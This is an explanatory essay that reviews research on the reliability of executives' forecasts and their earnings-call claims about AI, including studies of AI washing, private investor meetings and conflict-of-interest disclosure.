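Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, studied when chief executives use their stock options. Unlike a finance chief's guess about the stock market, this decision puts the executive's own money at risk. An option gives its holder the right to buy company shares at a preset price. A chief executive's pay, savings and career already depend on one company, so once the shares have risen far enough, she should normally use her options, sell the shares and spread the money across other investments.

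Malmendier and Tate had yearly records of chief executives' options and shares at 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994. Using standard assumptions about wealth and risk aversion, they calculated that an executive should have exercised at least part of a batch of options by its fifth year if the shares then stood more than 67% above the exercise price. They labelled an executive overconfident for failing to do so at least twice, which applied to 58 of the 113 who had the opportunity. A stricter measure counted only executives who held an option into its final year, usually the tenth, and 85 of 661 did. A third measure counted executives who kept buying their own company's shares.

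Executives who held past the 67% threshold did better than they would have by cashing in and buying the S&P 500 only about 46% of the time, which suggests that they weren't generally holding on because they knew good news was coming. This weakens the comparison with the costly signal in Leland and Pyle's model, where the owner knows the quality of her business. These executives took a real risk on a belief that, on average, earned them nothing extra. An AI founder who could sell freely and doesn't is probably sincere, but outsiders learn much less about whether the founder is right.

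The label also predicted how companies invested. For each extra dollar of cash flow, companies whose chief executives held options past the threshold invested about 23 cents more than others. Malmendier and Tate suggest that overconfident executives think investors undervalue their company, so they dislike selling new shares and invest most freely when the company already has cash. Using the stricter measure, they found a significant effect only in the fifth of companies that depended most on selling shares, where it was about 50 cents. Executives who had lost money by exercising late showed much the same pattern as other late exercisers, which makes inside knowledge an unlikely explanation.

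AI developers depend on selling shares, but the mechanism fits them badly because it requires investors who are less optimistic than the chief executive. A developer that raises money at a valuation near $1 trillion has found investors who share much of its optimism, so its spending is not limited to its own cash flow.

### The same forecast in confidence and in public

Japanese stock exchanges require listed companies to publish forecasts of sales and profits. The Ministry of Finance collects forecasts of the same figures at about the same time in a mandatory survey. The answers are confidential, and no agency may use them to penalise a company. In *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?*, Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan (2020) matched the two sets of forecasts to compare what managers told investors with something close to what the managers believed.

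Managers' confidential forecasts were too optimistic on average, so part of their error was sincere. Their public forecasts were usually lower. The gap between the two was as wide as the range covering the middle half of forecast errors for sales, and about a tenth as wide for profits. Low public forecasts are easier to beat, and companies whose managers earned more of their pay in bonuses published lower forecasts relative to their confidential ones. Investors did not fully adjust for this, since companies that had published forecasts below their confidential ones later surprised analysts and earned higher share returns.

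The pattern reversed for companies that named financing as their most pressing concern. They published forecasts above their confidential ones, particularly if they relied mainly on selling shares. The Japanese evidence therefore suggests discounting an AI developer's forecasts between funding rounds for strategic exaggeration as well as sincere optimism. It also suggests that a cash-rich cloud company's public guidance may understate what its managers expect.

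Evidence from the United States is more reassuring about companies that are raising money. A 1995 study by Frankel, McNichols and Wilson found that these companies' forecasts were unbiased, which later researchers credited to the threat of lawsuits. It is unclear how much that threat keeps a private developer accurate when it presents to a few chosen investors.

Charoenwong and colleagues also found that reported profits bunched just above the public forecast, but found no such bunching for sales or for the confidential forecasts. Managers seem to have adjusted profits to meet the public forecast. Strategic Finance's *The Trouble with Earnings Management* cites a 2015 study in which finance chiefs estimated that 20% of listed companies deliberately distort earnings while staying within US accounting rules. They were judging other companies, so the figure is only a rough guide to how common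 overstatement is. Still, accounting choices may help companies hit their profit forecasts, so their record on sales is a better test of forecasting.

### When investors cannot tell a lie from bad luck

US researchers had no confidential forecasts to compare, so Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, looked for signs in the forecast errors that managers had deliberately misled investors. A badly wrong forecast looks suspicious when a company's earnings are steady, but when earnings are hard to predict, investors cannot easily tell a misleading forecast from an unlucky one. Managers who want to mislead should therefore do it more in the second case, and in whichever direction suits them.

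Rogers and Stocken studied 955 annual forecasts of earnings per share from 600 companies between 1996 and 2000, issued on average 191 days before the financial year ended. They measured bias as the forecast minus the reported result, divided by the share price. They used signs such as disagreement among analysts, analysts' past errors and growth in cash flow to rate how hard each company's earnings were to predict. Among companies that were hard to predict, financially distressed ones issued more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones, with a t-statistic of 9 (about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance). Companies in industries with few competitors leaned towards pessimism, with a t-statistic of about 3.

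Sincere optimism could explain the forecasts from distressed companies, because a manager who is trying to rescue a business may believe in the rescue plan. It does not explain why managers with few competitors would forecast too low. Rogers and Stocken think these managers were trying to discourage new entrants, since companies in a profitable industry have more to lose from new competition. The version they later published in *The Accounting Review* also considered lawsuits and insiders' share trading, and again found that managers' willingness to mislead varied with investors' ability to detect it.

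Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that people should not conclude from "this very small study" that the law on forecasts should change. A 1995 act had made it harder to sue over forecasts that prove wrong, and opponents had called it a "license to lie". He also said that accounting scandals such as WorldCom's make forecasts harder to judge, because the reported earnings may be false too.

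The study complicates the advice to give bad news extra weight. Forecasts below analysts' expectations were, on average, just as optimistic as those above them. They overstated earnings by an average of 1.8% of the share price for bad news and 1.5% for good news, or 90 cents and 75 cents on a $50 share. Investors discounted good news when they had reason to think it was inflated, but they at first took bad news at face value and corrected the price over the next thirty trading days. An executive's admission that margins will shrink is therefore good evidence that they will, but it may understate by how much.

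### Good news with numbers attached

*The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts* (Hutton, Miller and Skinner, 2003) distinguishes two kinds of remarks that managers add to earnings forecasts: "soft talk", which is qualitative and cannot be checked later, and specific predictions that investors can check, such as a sales forecast. Managers offered soft talk about equally often with good and bad news, but attached checkable predictions more often to good news. Bad news moved share prices with or without checkable predictions, while good news moved them only when such predictions came with it.

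Price movements show what investors believed, which may differ from what was true. Rogers and Stocken found that investors trusted bad news too readily at first, so the 2003 result is best read as a description of what investors demand. That demand is reasonable, because a manager who forecasts both sales and margins has two more ways to be visibly wrong, which makes a false forecast riskier for her than vague enthusiasm. On this evidence, "demand exceeds supply" should persuade a listener less than "we will add a stated number of paying business customers by June".

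The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Study Finds Net Benefits of Properly Done Management Forecasts of Earnings* describes a review of the research that reached a similar view of numerical detail and found that markets also reward managers who forecast accurately and often. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2013) call accuracy an intuitive starting point, but argue for looking at whether a manager's forecast errors are predictable. Investors can correct exactly for a company that always delivers 10% more than it forecasts, but not for one that misses by 5% in a random direction.

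Listeners need several past forecasts to spot such a habit, and often don't have them. In Rogers and Stocken's sample, 62% of the companies forecast annual earnings in only one of the five years. Companies' previous errors also did not predict their next ones with statistical reliability, though the measure was poor because more than a third of the forecasts had no earlier forecast to compare with.

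### What executives know that analysts don't

Executives could still deserve attention despite their biases if they forecast better than informed outsiders. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, compared managers' and analysts' forecasts of annual earnings per share. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on their own decisions, which outsiders struggle to anticipate, for example when the company had unusually high inventories or spare capacity, or was making a loss. Analysts were more accurate when a company's fortunes moved with economic factors such as national output or energy costs. The two were about equally accurate on industry-wide matters.

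Many statements about AI mix these kinds of knowledge. A cloud executive probably knows better than any analyst when her company's new data centre will open, because the company largely controls the schedule. She can also see its order book. But when she predicts that businesses everywhere will keep increasing their spending on AI, she is making an industry forecast, and the 2012 study gives no reason to prefer her view to a good analyst's.

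CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021) reports that managers' accuracy relative to others improves by a little over 6% in downturns, apparently because they can better judge how a downturn will affect their own companies. Share prices did not rebound in the weeks after managers issued bad news, which suggests that investors had not panicked. If AI spending fell sharply, guidance from the companies affected may deserve more weight than it does during a boom.

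### From next year's earnings to AI in 2030

Most of this evidence concerns established, listed companies forecasting a figure that will be reported within a year and then audited. Cloud companies and chip makers resemble these companies, but AI developers' forecasts are probably less accurate. Their sales grow fast, analysts disagree about them and they have short track records, all of which make misleading forecasts harder to detect. They also need outside money, and in Japan that need was associated with inflated public forecasts.

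Rogers and Stocken found that managers' forecasts were more optimistic when made earlier, even within a single year. Relying on outside analysts is no easy remedy, because Bradshaw et al. (2010) found that assuming no change in earnings was more accurate than analysts' forecasts at longer horizons and for younger companies. But a no-change forecast of revenue would have been far too low for OpenAI, whose reported revenue in a single quarter of 2026 was about three-quarters of its total for 2025. Sceptics who assume a growing company will stay at past levels can be as wrong as its own executives.

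These studies also don't test claims about what a future AI model will be able to do. The nearest equivalent in ordinary business is a forecast about something other than earnings. *Management Earnings Forecasts and Other Forward-Looking Statements* concludes that managers who make such forecasts are more concerned with controlling the outcome than with someone checking it. If so, they should be most willing to talk about what they can control, such as spending plans and opening dates.

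Executives can be wrong even about figures they decide themselves, and sometimes their forecasts are too low. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta raised their combined forecast of 2026 capital spending by at least 12% between January and the autumn. Anyone who had lowered the January forecast to correct for hype would have ended up further from the autumn one.

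## AI claims on earnings calls compared with what companies did

An earnings forecast is easy to check because the company later reports the actual figure. Most remarks about AI on earnings calls contain no figure, and later filings don't show whether AI was really transforming the business. To test such remarks, researchers look for actions that should accompany them, such as hiring AI specialists, filing patents or buying equipment, and compare those actions with thousands of call transcripts.

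### Turning a transcript into data

The simplest method is to count positive and negative words. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald built the standard financial word lists for a 2011 paper, *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, because almost three-quarters of the words that one widely used general-purpose list treated as negative had no negative meaning in company filings. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, applied the Loughran and McDonald lists to AI. They counted the positive words in every sentence on a call that mentions AI or a related term, subtracted the negative words, and divided by the number of sentences in the call. The score measures tone, not whether the speaker is sincere.

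David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina tried to tell deceptive earnings calls from truthful ones in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (2012). They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to the accounts discussed on it, and looked for words that were more common on those calls. Their model did 6% to 16% better than random guessing on calls that weren't used to build it.

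A detector that beats a coin toss by a tenth, catching 55% of deceptive calls and wrongly flagging 45% of honest ones, would be too weak to judge a single call. If 50 of every 1,000 calls were deceptive, it would flag about 28 of them and about 428 honest ones. Only 6% of the flagged calls would be deceptive, barely more than the 5% among all calls. It's also unclear whether the same word patterns would expose a vague boast about AI, since companies never have to restate their accounts over one.

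Refusals to answer are easier to spot than lies. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina found in *Non-Answers During Conference Calls* (2021) that executives declined to answer about 11% of analysts' questions. Executives were more forthcoming before their companies raised capital. They declined more often in competitive industries, which fits Verrecchia's model of managers who stay silent because disclosure would help rivals. Treating every refusal as a sign of bad news would therefore produce many false alarms.

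Language models can use context to tell, for example, whether an executive is describing a plan or a result. *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies* (Jha, Qian and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to score earnings calls for how much managers expected capital spending to change. The scores agreed closely with finance chiefs' survey answers and predicted actual spending for up to nine quarters. Executives' remarks about investment in general therefore contain real information, and their remarks about AI may too.

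Checks on these models usually measure agreement with human readers. In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) had a model rate how much Chinese companies exaggerated their use of AI in their documents. On 500 documents, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those of human readers (1 would mean identical rankings). But the human readers saw only the same documents, so a company that exaggerates consistently could mislead both them and the model.

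### Talk and hiring at 721 American companies

The most detailed comparison of what companies say about AI with what they do is *AI Washing* (Li 2025), by Boyuan Li, a doctoral student at the University of Florida. Li examined whether companies that describe building AI go on to employ people who can build it. The sample covers 721 listed US companies from the start of 2016 to mid-2024, or 20,135 firm-quarters (one company in one quarter). It leaves out companies that never discussed AI and those with fewer than 100 employees in the data. Li also excluded the information and technology industries, including Microsoft and Alphabet, to focus on companies that use AI in their operations rather than sell it.

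Li measured AI talk in executives' prepared remarks. A program trained on each year's transcripts picked the 100 terms most closely related to "AI" that year, and ChatGPT answered eight questions about each passage that contained them. Li kept only passages about current AI work that the company was doing itself and that needed skilled staff. Each call's score reflects how often the terms appeared in those passages, relative to the length of the remarks. At least three-quarters of the calls scored zero.

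Li measured what companies did by using employees' résumés to calculate the share of a company's jobs whose descriptions mention AI. The average was 0.39% and the median only 0.04%. The measure seems sound, because companies that employed more AI staff than usual later filed more AI patents. A one-standard-deviation rise in the staff measure was associated with roughly a quarter more patents, while more talk about AI was associated with slightly fewer.

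Across companies, talk about AI predicted hiring. Adding up Li's estimates over eight quarters, a company that consistently scored one standard deviation higher on talk than a similar company would have about 80 more AI jobs per 10,000. But when Li compared each company with its own average, the link disappeared. A company that raised its talk by the same amount would have less than one extra AI job per 10,000, and none of the eight quarterly estimates was reliably different from zero. An investor can therefore learn something by comparing how much two unfamiliar companies talk about AI, but a sudden rise in one company's enthusiasm is poor evidence that it will hire.

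Staffing changes slowly, which limits the test. Once Li's statistical model accounted for each company's usual level, it explained 93% of the variation in AI staff, leaving little for AI talk to predict. Even so, the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect in any one quarter as large as most of those Li found when comparing companies.

Before 2019, a company that talked about AI more than usual later employed more AI staff, and five of the eight quarterly estimates were clearly positive. None of the estimates after 2019 was clearly positive. Li interprets this as a growing gap between what companies say and what they do, which is plausible because investors have also become more enthusiastic about AI. But Li also notes that recent jobs are more likely to lack descriptions, which could hide some hiring.

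In the July 2025 draft of the study, Li defined talk as statements about current AI work. Such statements can be true even if the company doesn't hire more AI staff the next year. In a 2026 conference poster of the study, Li counted only plans for future AI work within the company, which makes later hiring a fairer test. Talk still did not predict hiring within a company. Li also found 246 cases up to mid-2022 in which a company talked about AI and then did no AI hiring for two years. Most of these cases involved manufacturers, and smaller companies were more likely to talk without hiring.

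### What investors paid for the talk

Li also measured abnormal returns around earnings announcements. The results for a rise of one standard deviation differ between the two versions:

| | July 2025 draft | 2026 poster |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as talk | Current AI work within the company | Plans for AI work within the company |
| More talk, return over three days | +0.25% | +0.2% |
| More talk, return over about a year | +1.4%, or −1.2% if no AI staff followed | −1.9% |
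| More AI staff, return over about a year | +25% | +9.3% |

(The draft's text gives the three-day figure as 0.25 "basis point", which would be a hundredth of the size. The poster's 0.2% indicates that this was a slip.)

Both the draft and the poster show a small immediate gain from talking about AI, worth about $20 million to a $10 billion company. In the draft, talk was still associated with higher returns a year later, and only companies that then employed no AI staff for four quarters did worse. On the poster, the overall gains from talk reversed. The estimated return to AI staff also fell by more than half between the two versions, so the size of these long-run effects is uncertain even if their direction is right. One standard deviation in the share of staff working on AI is about thirty times the median company's share, so the large returns may reflect a small number of unusual companies.

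On the day of a call, investors could not have known which of the companies talking about AI would not go on to hire. A company that ran into trouble during the year would probably freeze hiring and see its shares fall, whether or not its executives had exaggerated. Poor returns don't prove dishonesty either, because investors can overpay for shares even when executives' statements are true. Jha and colleagues found that companies whose managers sounded most eager to invest had negative abnormal returns afterwards, although those companies did invest.

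*Speculation in the Age of AI*, a separate attempt to measure AI washing, found a similar early reaction. It compared companies' rankings on the prominence of AI keywords in their calls with their rankings on substantive AI efforts. Companies that ranked higher on keywords than on efforts were overvalued for the first three quarters.

Some professional investors seem to have given more weight to a company's AI staff than to its AI talk on earnings calls. Li used a language model to read the strategy sections of fund prospectuses and identified 98 funds that invest in AI companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's AI staff was associated with about 0.29 more of these funds holding its shares, compared with an average of 0.83. The same increase in AI talk was associated with only about 0.05 more, and the gain disappeared for companies that had no AI staff at the time. Funds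 in general distinguished less between staff and talk. Specialists can consult the sort of résumé data Li used, unlike an investor who hears only the call.

### Who talks without hiring

Li tested whether executives with more to gain from a higher share price talk more about AI. The measure is delta, the change in a chief executive's wealth when the company's share price rises 1%. A chief executive with a delta of $500,000 would gain $100,000 from the 0.2% share-price gain from extra talk. Li compared companies in the top fifth by delta with those in the bottom fifth, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more at the high-delta companies, while AI staff rose by at most 0.07 standard deviations more. The gap between talk and staff had changed similarly in both groups over the previous four quarters, which makes it less likely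 that the later difference continued an earlier trend.

Chief executives with large stakes may also be sincerely more enthusiastic about AI. An overconfident executive of the kind Malmendier and Tate describe might well promote AI before working out how many people to hire. Li's finding is consistent with both sincere enthusiasm and deliberate exaggeration.

Share sales separate the two explanations better. On the poster, Li looked at calls in the week before listed companies sold new shares. Executives talked much more about AI on those calls without hiring more AI staff, and the share price rose about seven times as much for a given amount of talk as at other times. If the usual gain is 0.2%, the gain before a share sale would be about 1.4%, and a company selling $500 million of new shares would raise about $7 million more. There is no obvious reason for sincere belief in AI to peak in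 the week before a share sale. Executives might talk more about AI because the company is raising money for an AI project, but then hiring should follow.

This agrees with the Japanese evidence that companies that need financing publish forecasts higher than their private ones. It also qualifies Gow and colleagues' finding, because executives may answer more questions before raising capital and still give more optimistic answers.

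### The same comparison in China

Wen and Guo repeated the exercise on about 2,300 listed Chinese companies from 2018 to mid-2025, excluding financial, software and information technology companies. They measured talk by combining AI keywords with the model's rating of exaggeration in charts and slides. A company scores higher if it illustrates an ambitious claim with stock images than if it shows a system's design or test results.

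Their main result matches Li's. Companies that talked more about AI also invested more, but a company that increased its talk did not go on to invest more. Among companies that found it harder to raise money, more talk was followed by slightly less investment two and three quarters later. However, no part of the investment measure is specific to AI. It combines the share of patents that protect real inventions, spending on software and data, and the share of pay that goes to technical staff, so a company could cut its AI work and still score well by patenting inventions unrelated to AI.

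Wen and Guo classed a firm-quarter as AI washing if the company ranked in the top 30% of its industry for talk about AI and then had below-median investment over the following year. They present the resulting share, 12.4% of firm-quarters, as a sign of how common the practice is. But if talk and investment were unrelated, about 15% of firm-quarters (half of 30%) would fall in that category by chance. The 12.4% therefore results from their choice of cutoffs and cannot show how many companies were misleading anyone.

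Share prices reacted more strongly than in the United States. One standard deviation more AI talk was associated with abnormal returns of about 1.2% over the seven days around an earnings announcement. After 180 days, shares of companies in the washing category had lost about 7% for each extra standard deviation of talk. Short-term investment funds bought shares in companies that talked a lot about AI, including those in the washing category, while long-term investors reduced their stakes in the washing companies.

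Wen and Guo credit this to long-term investors' visits to company sites, where staff and equipment are harder to fake than slides. The idea is reasonable, and they cite earlier research on the value of such visits. But their reported regressions include no measure of visits, so they show only that long-term investors sold. These investors may have recognised the exaggeration or sold because the business was weak in other ways. The washing category depends on later investment, so companies could also have invested less because they lost committed shareholders.

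Wen and Guo found that companies in the washing category had also talked more than their industry peers about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, and found no sign that they built businesses in either. An outside investor can easily do the same by searching a company's old transcripts for the previous fashionable technology and checking whether the company built a business in it.

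### When the talkers did spend

Some evidence links AI talk to higher share returns. *Verba volant, transcripta manent*, a European Central Bank working paper by Ca' Zorzi, Manu and Lopardo (2025), used language models to measure how much S&P 500 companies discussed generative AI between 2014 and 2023. A one-point rise in the share of discussion about generative AI was associated with a 0.26% higher quarterly return in excess of a benchmark. After ChatGPT's release, the share prices of companies exposed to generative AI rose about 2.4% a quarter. Earnings expectations improved only modestly, so the gains came mostly from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit.

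This appears to conflict with Li's poster, but the two studies cover different companies and periods. The S&P 500 includes the big technology companies that Li excluded, and the European study stops at the end of 2023, leaving little time for prices to fall back after the enthusiasm that followed ChatGPT. The returns in both studies don't show whether the claims were true.

Company spending provides a more direct test. *AI Hype or Reality?* (Bass, Dueholm and colleagues), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in October 2024, examined whether companies were acting on their growing talk about AI. The number of sentences about AI on earnings calls had risen more than fivefold after ChatGPT's release, but the paper found no similar rise in spending on equipment or research.

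Optimistic AI talk had become a better guide to companies' investment by 2025. Kalyani, who had worked on the 2024 test, and Li of the San Francisco Fed (a different Li from the one who wrote *AI Washing*) classed a company as AI-positive if its score for optimistic AI talk was more than one standard deviation above the long-run average. Investment by AI-positive companies grew more slowly than investment by other companies in 2023, but about 25 percentage points faster in the first three quarters of 2025. AI-positive companies accounted for all the growth in capital spending by listed US companies since early 2024, while spending at the others shrank slightly.

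AI-positive companies' capital spending rose 11% in 2025, and 10 of those 11 points came from the largest 1% of companies by assets, mostly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Smaller companies that sounded just as positive about AI did not raise their investment significantly.

Most of the results are consistent once you account for company size. Boyuan Li's main tests count every company equally, and the typical company's extra talk about AI led to little action. A few very large companies dominate economy-wide totals, and they said they would spend heavily on data centres and did.

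Other studies find that talk and action on AI match across groups of companies. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, found that industries whose executives described more use of generative AI on calls also mentioned it more in job advertisements. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) reports that companies with more AI-skilled staff were more likely to disclose AI activity, and that disclosure was associated with later growth in sales, employment and investment. Li also found this pattern across companies. It can arise simply because large, growing companies both do more and talk more.

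Soto, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, compared the language of earnings calls with that of AI research papers to build an index of companies' AI activity (Soto 2025). When the index rose sharply, growth in capital spending rose for about a year, but productivity and employment showed no significant effect. Executives' talk about AI thus seems to predict companies' spending better than the gains from that spending.

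The cloud companies depend on those gains too because, as Kalyani and Li note, they are spending to meet demand from smaller companies that are also optimistic about AI.

### Confident calls and cautious surveys

On earnings calls, executives are almost always positive about AI's effect on productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) covers about 490,000 calls by 5,198 US companies from 2000 to 2025. A language model sorted about 911,000 sentences about productivity by tone, by whether they mentioned AI, and by whether they were about the past, present or future. By the end of 2025, about 15% of these sentences mentioned AI. Of the sentences that mentioned AI, 95% described productivity as rising, compared with 75% of the others.

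Almost everyone makes positive statements, so a positive statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the 5% who say something else deserve more attention. Analysts do not seem to weigh statements this way. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) used language models to rewrite executives' presentations with a different emphasis but the same figures, and found that analysts reacted too strongly to optimism and too weakly to talk of risk.

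About 95% of the AI sentences also concerned future gains, compared with about three-quarters of other sentences about productivity. The executives sound confident, but they are mostly not claiming that AI has already raised productivity. Much of the exaggeration could therefore come from listeners hearing "AI will make us more efficient" as "AI is making us more efficient". The St. Louis economists give no error rate for the model's labels, but the labels would have to be very inaccurate to overturn a 95% majority.

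Executives give a more sober account when researchers ask them directly. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with central banks and a university that already ran regular business surveys. Most respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, and those in the US and British surveys are not paid to take part. They have far less reason to impress a central bank's researchers than to impress shareholders.

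About 69% of the companies used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to their company's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. More than 90% said the same about employment. The first version of the paper, in February, reported no impact at over 80% of companies, and the March revision raised this to nine in ten. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

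The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percent a year. The Americans among them expected 2.25%. Executives on calls and in the survey agree that most of the gains lie ahead, but those surveyed expected the gains to be modest. An investor who hears that AI will transform a company's productivity could take 1.4% over three years as the starting estimate for an ordinary company and ask why this one would do better.

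The survey has limits. Most companies are small, while those that hold earnings calls are large, and executives at larger companies expected bigger gains. The forecasts are also insider testimony, and insiders disagree. US employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise employment at their companies by 0.5% over three years, while executives expected a 0.7% fall. Sales per employee may also miss benefits to customers, such as lower prices or better service.

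A smaller survey helps explain why the effects look slight. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) questioned 734 executives and found that most companies used AI shallowly, mainly through paid subscriptions. They also describe a productivity paradox like those that followed earlier technologies, and think the likely cause is that revenue takes time to catch up. If so, today's reports of no effect are weak evidence about returns in 2030, but much better evidence against an executive's claim that the returns have already arrived across the economy.

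## How listeners treat private meetings and interested advisers

Executives describe AI's effects more soberly to survey researchers than on earnings calls, so investors might hope they are also franker in private meetings. Park and Soltes (2017) report, from a survey of hundreds of investor relations officers, that 70% of companies let investors talk privately to senior executives. Studies of share trading suggest that some investors learn something useful this way, but experiments suggest that most people are poor at judging how far to believe a speaker who has an interest in the answer.

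### Who gained from a private meeting

Many companies keep no lasting record of their private meetings with investors, and others forbid staff to share the records. One company opened its records to Solomon and Soltes on condition that they not name it. *What Are We Meeting For?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015) describes it as a New York Stock Exchange company worth between $2 billion and $10 billion. Between November 2004 and March 2010, its senior managers held 935 one-on-one meetings with 340 institutional investors. Solomon and Soltes compared those meetings with the quarterly reports in which large American investors must disclose their shareholdings.

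The investors who met managers traded well afterwards. After quarters when they bought more heavily than usual, the company's shares beat similar shares by about 3.1% a month. After the other quarters, the shares lagged by about 3.5% a month. Their trades in quarters without a meeting did not predict returns, so general skill is an unlikely explanation, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). These gains are large and come from one company's shares over little more than five years, so they probably overstate the value of a typical meeting.

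Hedge funds showed a measurable benefit from the meetings, but pension funds, banks and investment advisers did not. Anyone in the room could have profited from news of a coming takeover, so Solomon and Soltes suspect that the hedge funds asked better questions or could fit a vague answer into research they had already done. The funds may also have asked for meetings when they already had a theory to test. Meetings at conferences, whose dates neither side chose, produced similar results. This is some evidence against that explanation, though a fund could still decide whether to attend.

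Investors who met managers in the same quarter also tended to trade in the same direction. An outsider who sees five funds buy after meeting the same chief executive should treat them much like five insiders who share one source.

In *Corporate jets and private meetings with investors* (2018), Bushee, Gerakos and Lee studied more companies by using about 400,000 corporate jet flights to infer when managers were visiting shareholders. They looked for three-day periods with flights both to financial centres and to other cities where institutions held a lot of the company's shares. Investors made trading gains only at companies with complex information and infrequent private meetings. Prices moved only slightly more than usual during such trips. In the 2012 draft, which covered 396 companies, the increase was 3.7% for trips to several financial centres, which would turn a typical 2% move into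 about 2.07%.

Executives also use company jets to visit factories and go on holiday, so flights are an imprecise measure of meetings. Bradley, Jame and Williams (2021), in *Non-Deal Roadshows, Informed Trading, and Analyst Conflicts of Interest*, used better data on more than 40,000 investor tours from 2013 to 2019, collected from a financial news service that relies partly on leaks from brokerage staff. Over the next quarter, the third of shares that institutions near the places visited had bought most beat the third they had sold most by 1.43%, more than six times the gap for institutions elsewhere. Individual investors' trades became less well informed in the weeks after a tour.

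Private access therefore seems to have some value, particularly to expert investors in companies that are hard to understand and rarely meet investors. An AI developer that picks its investors fits that description. But the investors in these studies could profit by selling as well as buying, whereas a developer's early backers often can't sell quickly. The studies also don't show that executives were candid, since a hedge fund can learn a lot from an evasive answer.

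### What managers may tell a chosen investor

In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Regulation FD. It forbids managers to give selected investors material information that the company has not made public. Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would consider it important when deciding whether to invest. Managers may still supply minor details that an investor can combine with her own research, under what lawyers call the "mosaic" theory.

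The 2012 draft on corporate jets gives the example of an invitation-only conference in 2007, where the finance chief of the food company Del Monte said that tuna supplies were low because the fish were swimming below the nets, and that he expected this to end within two months. Only an investor who had already studied the tuna business could have made much use of this. If he had added that margins would drop by 5%, he would have come much closer to breaking the rule.

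The boundary between what companies may and may not disclose privately is vague, and investors test it. The SEC had brought only thirteen enforcement cases by 2019. According to Quartz's *Big investors spend 2 billion a year to get special access*, Park and Soltes analysed 1,200 questions from 66 private discussions at two companies, and some sought information that the companies could break the rules by disclosing. Careful reflection by company staff may not help. In the *Behind Closed Doors* experiment, 133 experienced investor relations officers engaged in more selective disclosure when they thought harder about whether information was material.

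An executive at a listed chip maker who privately says that AI demand is much stronger than the company's guidance implies may be breaking the law. If she is obeying the law, her general assurance should add little to what the company has already published. An investor would do better to ask about details, such as which parts are hardest to get.

Regulation FD covers companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file regular reports there. It does not bind companies without publicly traded securities, so a private AI developer may show its gross margin to one investor and withhold it from another, though the laws against fraud still apply when it sells shares. A meeting with such a company can therefore be worth far more than a meeting with a listed one.

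A bare assurance that margins are "healthy" is also less convincing, because the developer could lawfully have opened its accounts. Its vagueness counts against it, as it would against Grossman's apple seller. Fear that the figures will reach competitors is a weaker excuse if the investor offers to sign a confidentiality agreement.

Information shared in confidence can persuade people for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Trust is a two way street* (2025) suggests that people rely more on advisers who show trust in them. A founder who says "I haven't told anyone else this" may be telling the truth about that but be wrong about the company's margins.

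### When advisers admit their interest

A common remedy for bias is to make speakers reveal what they stand to gain. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes an experiment by Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, published in 2005, that tested whether this protects listeners. In it, 147 students acted as either advisers or listeners. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Listeners read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. They earned more for accurate guesses.

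Some advisers also earned more when the listener guessed accurately. Others earned more when the listener guessed too high. In half of these groups, the listener saw this disclosed in large type under the suggestion. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, listener not told | Adviser gains from high guesses, listener told |
|---|---|---|---|
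| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Listener's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing advisers' conflict of interest raised their average suggestion by $4.00 and listeners' average guess by $1.33, so listeners removed about two-thirds of the extra exaggeration. The rise in guesses could be due to chance, but the increase in listeners' errors was statistically significant. With disclosure, listeners earned less ($1.25 a round instead of $1.59) and advisers earned more, though both differences fell just short of significance.

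The jars were a flawed test because students tended to underestimate them, so exaggerated advice sometimes pushed a listener closer to the truth. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual guesses varied widely. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people priced four Pittsburgh houses, and each listener kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 when the listener did not know about this incentive and $255,000 when the listener did. This time listeners discounted the advice significantly, but *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they still earned less when they knew about the conflict.

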